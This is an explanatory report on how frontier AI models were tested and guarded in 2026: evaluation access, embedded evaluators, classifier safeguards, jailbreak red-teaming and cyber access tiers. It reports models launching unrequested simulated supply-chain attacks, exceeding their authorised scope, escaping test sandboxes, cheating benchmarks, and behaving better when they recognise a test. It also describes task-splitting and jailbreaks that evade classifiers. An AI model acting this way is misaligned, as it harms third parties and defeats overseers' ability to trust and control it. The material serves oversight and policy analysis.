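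AISI's best-known result on model behaviour concerns GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on, so the damage can spread to everyone who installs it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the targets were simulations of maintainers, the people who look after freely available software.

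The test took place in a simulation, so no real system was harmed. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. The 29.2% therefore describes what the model was inclined and able to do in one tempting situation without that safeguard, not how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. The result still matters because safeguards sometimes fail. AISI published it on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

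Socket also describes a simulation whose results point the other way. Testers recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, the older model. In the flagged cases Astra had, for example, read company messages without authorisation and bypassed a safeguard on a live system. Astra therefore had fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol, although it completed more than four times as many attacks in AISI's test. Both results can be accurate, and a single figure for how well a model behaves would hide the difference between them. Most of the 54,218 tasks probably gave the models little reason to misbehave. Completing an attack also takes skill as well as a tendency to attempt it, so a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts.

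Behaviour tests can stop a release. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a similar account, in which the new agent went beyond the scope of its tasks.

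OpenAI gave up a planned product over this, which is better evidence that it takes the tests seriously than a promise would be. But the three categories in its framework all cover dangerous abilities, and none covers whether a model stays within its assignment. The company decided for itself how much disobedience was too much. Outsiders have no published standard for checking that decision, or a decision to go ahead with the next model.

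### What weakens a test

A model's measured performance depends heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, on the same 32-step range, raising the amount of text a model could read and write during an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%. The researchers saw no plateau. A tester who stops at the smaller budget will underestimate what a well-funded attacker can get from the model, and an attacker needs no special skill to spend more. In practice, some tests have omitted even basic elicitation techniques, as Anthropic found in its own review of its first year. Testers respond by raising budgets, trying several sets of tools and training the model further on the task. They can also report how performance changes with effort, so that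 readers can see whether it was still rising when the test ended.

Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Testers call such a benchmark saturated. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. By May 2026, it considered any value above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. New tasks of that length are expensive because someone has to write them and skilled people have to spend days doing them for comparison.

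Cheating also makes these measurements harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes overstates the model's skill at the tasks, but counting them as failures may understate what it could have done honestly. METR can publish the figure under both treatments, but a developer still has to decide which one to compare with a threshold.

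Testers are often short of time as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, testers can try known methods and find obvious problems, but they can rarely build a new test or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. A longer window delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so that they work with a different version from the one the public gets.

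#### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. This especially undermines behaviour tests, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass them all and still behave badly after release. A model can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because training rewards responses that graders like and artificial scenarios tend to resemble one another.

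In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

Recognising a test also changes how a model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often noted in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers varied how much it dwelt on this, they found that greater awareness reduced covert rule-breaking. Some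 of the improvement may therefore have come from the model believing it was in a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises later joint work, which found that as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for.

By February 2026 the problem was severe enough to stop an assessment. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, Apollo found in preliminary testing that the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment.

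Testers have several partial remedies when a model can tell it is being tested. They can read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer, and set aside runs in which it mentions a test, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down. They can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. Developers can also find and suppress the patterns of activity inside the model that accompany this recognition. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose in some cases. Testers can also examine what models did when nobody was testing them, but this requires access to the developer's internal records.

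Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered other organisations' real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts both cases. Testers push a model hardest before they know what it can do, often with its safeguards off, so the test environment has to be secure enough to contain the worst result the test might produce.

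### Who tests, and how much they may see

A developer's own staff run most of the tests. They know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Government institutes, including AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also test models before release. So do specialist outside organisations such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. How much they can do depends on the access the developer gives them.

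Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have. They propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers and reasoning, including from helpful-only versions and with classifiers switched off | Outline of the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Whether obvious dangers exist; only basic assurance if they find none |
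| AL2 | Train the model further, control how it picks words, see the probabilities behind its answers | Detailed methods of the company's tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the model's ability, and where its safeguards are weak |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity, examine classifiers directly | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate, including of hidden abilities, and whether the company's claims hold up |

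The step from AL1 to AL2 helps most with rare events. Suppose a model picks a dangerous word in one answer out of a thousand. A tester who can only send requests will need about a thousand of them to see it once, while a tester who sees the probabilities can read the 0.1% directly. Further training helps when a model refuses a task or deliberately does it badly, because a small amount of training on similar tasks may reveal the ability. At AL3, a tester may find signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal activity, even when its answers show none.

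Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. They based the levels on public information and their own reading of the European code, which is open to interpretation. They also warn that one kind of access does not replace another. A tester with full documentation but no access to the model's internals would still struggle to find a hidden flaw, and deep access is of little use to someone who has only a week.

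Developers worry that testers could leak trade secrets, or details of safeguards that would help an attacker. Arranging access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could probably contain the risks with ordinary precautions, such as keeping the weights on their own servers, logging what testers do and giving them temporary accounts. They consider AL2 access clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026 they found no case of outside evaluators having AL3 access to a closed model.

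METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an example of a fairly generous arrangement from before developers began to embed evaluators. METR could query the final model and a version without guardrails, and could read the raw chain of thought. This model access counts as AL1 in the table. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its key safety claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of its report, so readers could take them into account, but they could not know what METR would have written without them.

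### Embedded evaluators, from pledge to practice

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise that day. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for embedding on the grounds that a company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but an outsider who has seen the material can publish a reasoned conclusion instead.

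Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic itself says evaluators need independence, including financial independence from the company, which is hard to reconcile with Accenture's business ties to it.

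The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, comes much closer to the pledge. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, desks and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so the final terms seem to reflect some bargaining.

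Anthropic gives this access only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo and two research laboratories: Transluce, which studies how models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table compares their terms with those of METR at Anthropic.

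| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions it may dispute |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Its findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable |
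| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Its report after redactions, with no results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These assessments address some of the weaknesses of ordinary tests. Apollo's team of six has four months to investigate, among other questions, whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Records of that use cover real work, in which a model has less reason to suspect a test. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in training and set its own priorities within the chosen run. If Goodfire gets the deep access to internal systems it describes, its work would go beyond any that Charnock and colleagues had found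 in January.

But the access is not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Starting in early December, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will spend six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers only computing and workspace.

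Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her and reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what it learns in such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

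These limits matter because employees can tell an outsider where to look. An evaluator that sees only what it knew to request will tend to miss what the company overlooked or would prefer to hide. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's brief at Anthropic does include that company's practices.

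Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the arrangement as a retreat. They had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise". The three have an obvious grievance, but Transluce's description of its own access supports them on the main point. Justified or not, the dismissals may also make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

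OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the approved list. It also plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027 that will include broader access.

Even evaluators with an employee's access may have more material than they can review themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The three investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants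 independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar objection to the Anthropic arrangement, saying that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

Evaluators can at least disclose the limits on their access. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

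## Blocking misuse once the model is in use

Tests before release can show that a model would help an attacker, but they cannot stop the attacker from asking for that help. A developer that releases the model through a hosted service can still put several safeguards between a dangerous request and a useful answer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI arranges them. OpenAI had rated these models High for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons, so its framework required safeguards before release.

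### One request, several layers

When a user asks a hosted model how to purify a chemical that governments restrict because it can be used as a weapon, the first layer of defense is the model itself. Its developer has trained it to decline such requests, and it usually does. This training stops most people who ask plainly and adds almost nothing to the cost of producing an answer.

Refusal is only a learned tendency, so a user may find a wording that gets past it. Testers call such a method a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests.

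The next layer is a set of classifiers. An input classifier checks the request before the model responds and can stop a dangerous one that the model would have accepted. An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it and can stop a dangerous answer to a request that looked innocent. The classifiers may catch a wording that gets past the model's training. OpenAI trains its refusals and its classifiers separately so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

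In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two larger models in the family, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. When that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the service pauses until a separate check determines whether to continue. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber cases.

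Account review catches users who keep trying after the classifiers block their requests. Each attempt on its own may look like a misunderstanding, so automated systems look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to obtain working laboratory instructions, and pass some accounts to human reviewers. Review takes longer than blocking an answer, so it may come too late to stop the first harmful answer.

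The developer then decides what to do about the user. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, or suspend or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Someone who loses an account can open another or go to a competitor. The police could still pursue that person if OpenAI referred the case to them, but the card's section on enforcement does not mention referrals.

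Of these layers, only the refusal training travels with a downloaded copy, and whoever holds the copy can remove it cheaply.

### How a developer builds a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic uses. It starts with a "constitution", which lists in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes naming common medicines and explaining school chemistry. The researchers found the allowed list essential for limiting needless refusals. Without it, a classifier may learn to block the whole subject.

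A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers in every category. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent new attacks. They mix in ordinary harmless requests and train a language model to tell the two kinds apart. If a new danger appears, they can amend the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

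At each word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a set level, the service stops the answer. A lower level catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers, so the share of attacks caught means little unless the developer also reports the share of harmless answers blocked at the same level.

### What the tests of Anthropic's classifiers found

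Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers chose this goal because a novice making a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with most of the steps and usually cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red-teaming, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show a success, but a fault in the surrounding software had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

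The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of attacks by humans were on the prototype, not on this version.

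Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older design judged answers without seeing the requests that led to them, and some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The researchers first built a classifier that reads the request and answer together, which worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a check that uses little compute in front of a stronger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on internal activity the model has already produced. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores.

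| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

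An attack counted as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious breach, after 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions.

The clearest gain is the drop in compute. The new system uses 3.5% of the compute that the older classifiers used. If those added about as much as the 23.7% measured in 2025, the new system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This is a rough estimate, because the two older systems were not identical. Refusals fell by less than a comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, since the older design refused only 0.073% of requests at the settings used in the later study.

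It is unclear how much stronger this design is than the previous one. At the previous design's breach rate, testers would have found one or two serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, and they found one in the new design. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the paid programme had found universal jailbreaks in the previous design, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

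### Finding a hundred requests in a hundred million

Dangerous requests are rare, which makes even an accurate classifier hard to use. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

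Blocking every flagged request may be tolerable, because it stops 95 dangerous requests and most of the 100,000 people it inconveniences can reword the question or look elsewhere. Suspending every flagged account would be indefensible, because the company would punish about a thousand innocent people for each attacker. Human review of every alarm is hardly practical. At five minutes per alarm, it would take more than a thousand full-time reviewers, who would see so few real cases that they might start to dismiss them.

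A second check reduces the alarms to a manageable number. Suppose a stronger classifier examines only the flagged requests, keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones. About 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, which a dozen reviewers could handle, but the system now misses ten dangerous requests a day instead of five. Anthropic's and OpenAI's two-stage systems use this approach.

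The calculation assumes that the second classifier does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely about jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. This helps explain why the combination worked better than either alone.

Repeated alarms are also better evidence of misuse than single ones. If two million accounts in the example send 50 requests each and the false alarms fall at random, only about 40 harmless accounts a day will trigger three or more alarms. An attacker who sends ten dangerous requests will almost certainly trigger at least three.

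### Who is wrongly refused

In practice, false alarms fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Suppose biologists, chemists and security specialists send 1% of the requests in the example but trigger half of the false alarms. The classifier would then wrongly flag 5% of their requests, fifty times the average, and nearly half of these specialists would trigger three alarms in a day. Account review, which worked well when errors were random, would put thousands of innocent specialists under suspicion.

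Average refusal rates don't show how many refusals affect virologists. Anthropic's 0.05% would amount to 50,000 refusals a day on the example's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found, however, that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. OpenAI restricts help with troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, which someone developing a vaccine might well need. Only verified researchers can apply for fuller access.

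The same problem is more acute in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The same request could come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI expects the new safeguards to inconvenience some harmless users, and it lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

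Developers can reduce needless refusals through training, but they may lose some safety in return. On one of OpenAI's test sets, GPT-5.4 handled 69.6% of harmless questions about advanced biology without refusing unnecessarily, GPT-5.5 handled 91.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol handled 98.9%. On severe biological requests, the share of responses that were not unsafe fell from 96.1% to 95.8% and then to 94.3%. These tests used difficult cases and left out the classifiers, so the results do not measure how often the whole service fails. A developer might accept a slightly more permissive model in exchange for fewer needless refusals if the service has other safeguards.

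### How long experts take to find a way through

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers that were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the time AISI's experts needed to find the jailbreaks had risen sharply. The table adds later results that OpenAI reported from AISI's tests of OpenAI's models.

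| System | Kind of misuse | Time experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed models released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Later of the two | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round so far |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI writes in the model's system card that it then updated the safeguards, but that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the one OpenAI provided. Other outside testers helped check later configurations, and OpenAI says the final one blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that their campaigns had verified. This is useful evidence, but it does not show whether AISI's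 testers could have got through again.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that AISI reported. AISI nevertheless expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

These times are a rough guide to how long a criminal would need. While testing GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could see the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, none of which a real attacker would have. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but an attacker can spend months on the problem, and many people can try at once.

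The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found biological misuse to be one of the most heavily defended areas, and often found jailbreaks much more easily elsewhere, so the biological and cyber results should not be read as a single trend. In some cases a model answered a malicious request without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

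Automation makes expert hours a less reliable measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also runs automated searches, and used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. When nothing blocked the best jailbreak, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. The safeguards in place at the time cut this to 10%, and further repairs cut it to zero, though only for that attack.

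### When each part looks harmless

A classifier that judges each request separately can miss a harmful task that somebody has split into harmless-looking parts. Making a dangerous substance involves ordinary chemistry, and attacking a network involves routine questions about software. Lowering the classifier's threshold enough to catch these requests would also block students and engineers who ask the same things.

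Classifiers that run on the whole conversation recover some of the missing context, and account review can connect conversations from different days. Neither helps much if the user spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models. Each company then sees only a fragment, and may have no reason to find it suspicious.

Splitting a task takes skill, though, because the user has to know what the parts are, recognise a wrong answer and put the results together. A beginner who could do all this would need the model less. Screening therefore protects better against the amateurs described in the lower weapons thresholds than against the expert teams in the higher ones.

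OpenAI makes a related argument about cyberattacks. It says a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. This is true only if a failed step sends the attacker back to the beginning. If each of 50 steps has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and one failure ends the attempt, the attacker finishes about once in 200 tries. If the attacker can repeat a failed step, about 56 requests are enough on average. Suspending accounts quickly can bring the second case closer to the first. A universal jailbreak removes the obstacle, which is why OpenAI concentrates on finding those.

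### Whether delay is enough

Critics can fairly say that such safeguards only delay an attacker. AISI has broken every system it has tested, and OpenAI itself thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. A single success could be enough to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic.

Defenders of safeguards reply that safeguards are meant to delay attackers, demand more effort from them and make them easier to detect. Many would-be attackers will give up if a jailbreak takes days. The attempts also leave records on the developer's servers, so if an attacker needs six hours, the company has six hours to notice. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. OpenAI's search found a jailbreak that caused almost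 no such loss, so a developer cannot count on this effect.

The delay also shrinks once somebody publishes a working method, as in AISI's ten-minute case. Most of the effort goes into finding a jailbreak, and everyone else can then use it with little effort until the developer fixes it. How quickly the developer learns of a jailbreak and fixes it may therefore matter as much as how long the jailbreak took to find.

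The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a broader case for delay. Dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce over time, so nobody can ensure that every model with a given ability will have good safeguards. But strong protection on the most capable and widely used models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders can use a new ability before attackers can easily do so. The buffer may be short. In 2026, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

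The value of a few months' delay depends on the danger. A software company can repair many flaws in that time, if its customers install the updates. Preparing for a new pathogen usually takes longer, because it may require new vaccines, factories and stocks of equipment. The case for delay is therefore stronger for cyberattack than for biological weapons, yet the safeguards that AISI has tested last longer against biological misuse.

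## Deciding who gets access to which capabilities

A few months' delay helps defenders only if they use the time to repair their systems, which requires many of the abilities that safeguards block. Defenders and attackers use some of the same methods even after someone has found a flaw. A security team often writes a working attack on its own system to confirm that a flaw is real, then runs it again after the repair to check that it fails. An intruder could use the same attack on any system whose owner has not installed the repair.

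When someone asks a model for a working cyberattack, it helps to know who is asking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten members of the public who ask means harm, but only one in a thousand verified security staff does. Refusing the public would turn away nine honest people for each attacker stopped, while refusing the verified staff would turn away 999. Developers therefore sort users into access tiers, each with its own checks and capabilities.

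### Structured access

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) describes how a developer can let people use a trained model without giving them a file they could copy, and can choose which uses to allow. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building, and to laboratories that screen orders for DNA before printing it.

Publishing part of the information doesn't work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could either get no text or find substitute code online and get everything. Shevlane argues that no partial disclosure gives users only the knowledge they need for beneficial uses. He puts GPT-2's staged release in the same category because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at deception.

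Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medicine from the training data, but vetting users and turning away those who plan to make diagnoses would keep the medical knowledge available to everyone else. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape the use controls. Both sets of controls are much easier to enforce on a hosted service. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only to approved users. OpenAI sorted their projects into those it considered safe, those it prohibited and those it judged case by case.

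### How an access tier works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) shows how detailed these arrangements have become. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
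| Red Team Access | Also authorised attacks on systems, to test them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. For Defense Access, applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and attest that they protect their accounts. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must also document its security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must show the team's skill, for example with professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test, and attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices.

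Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply. Every tier prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally retains users' data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt from retention, and its staff can review automated warnings. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its limit on users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

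Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how the access tiers change what a user can do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 runs at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 runs, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without safeguards as 67.6%.

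So the classifiers do not restrain Red Team users on these tasks. Anthropic is relying on having approved the right people, on those people keeping their accounts secure, and on noticing misuse in the records. The test also does not measure how often Defense Access still blocks work it is supposed to permit, which is what defenders most want to know.

### Three ways to divide users

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it was withholding from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the participants were eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it admitted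 about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

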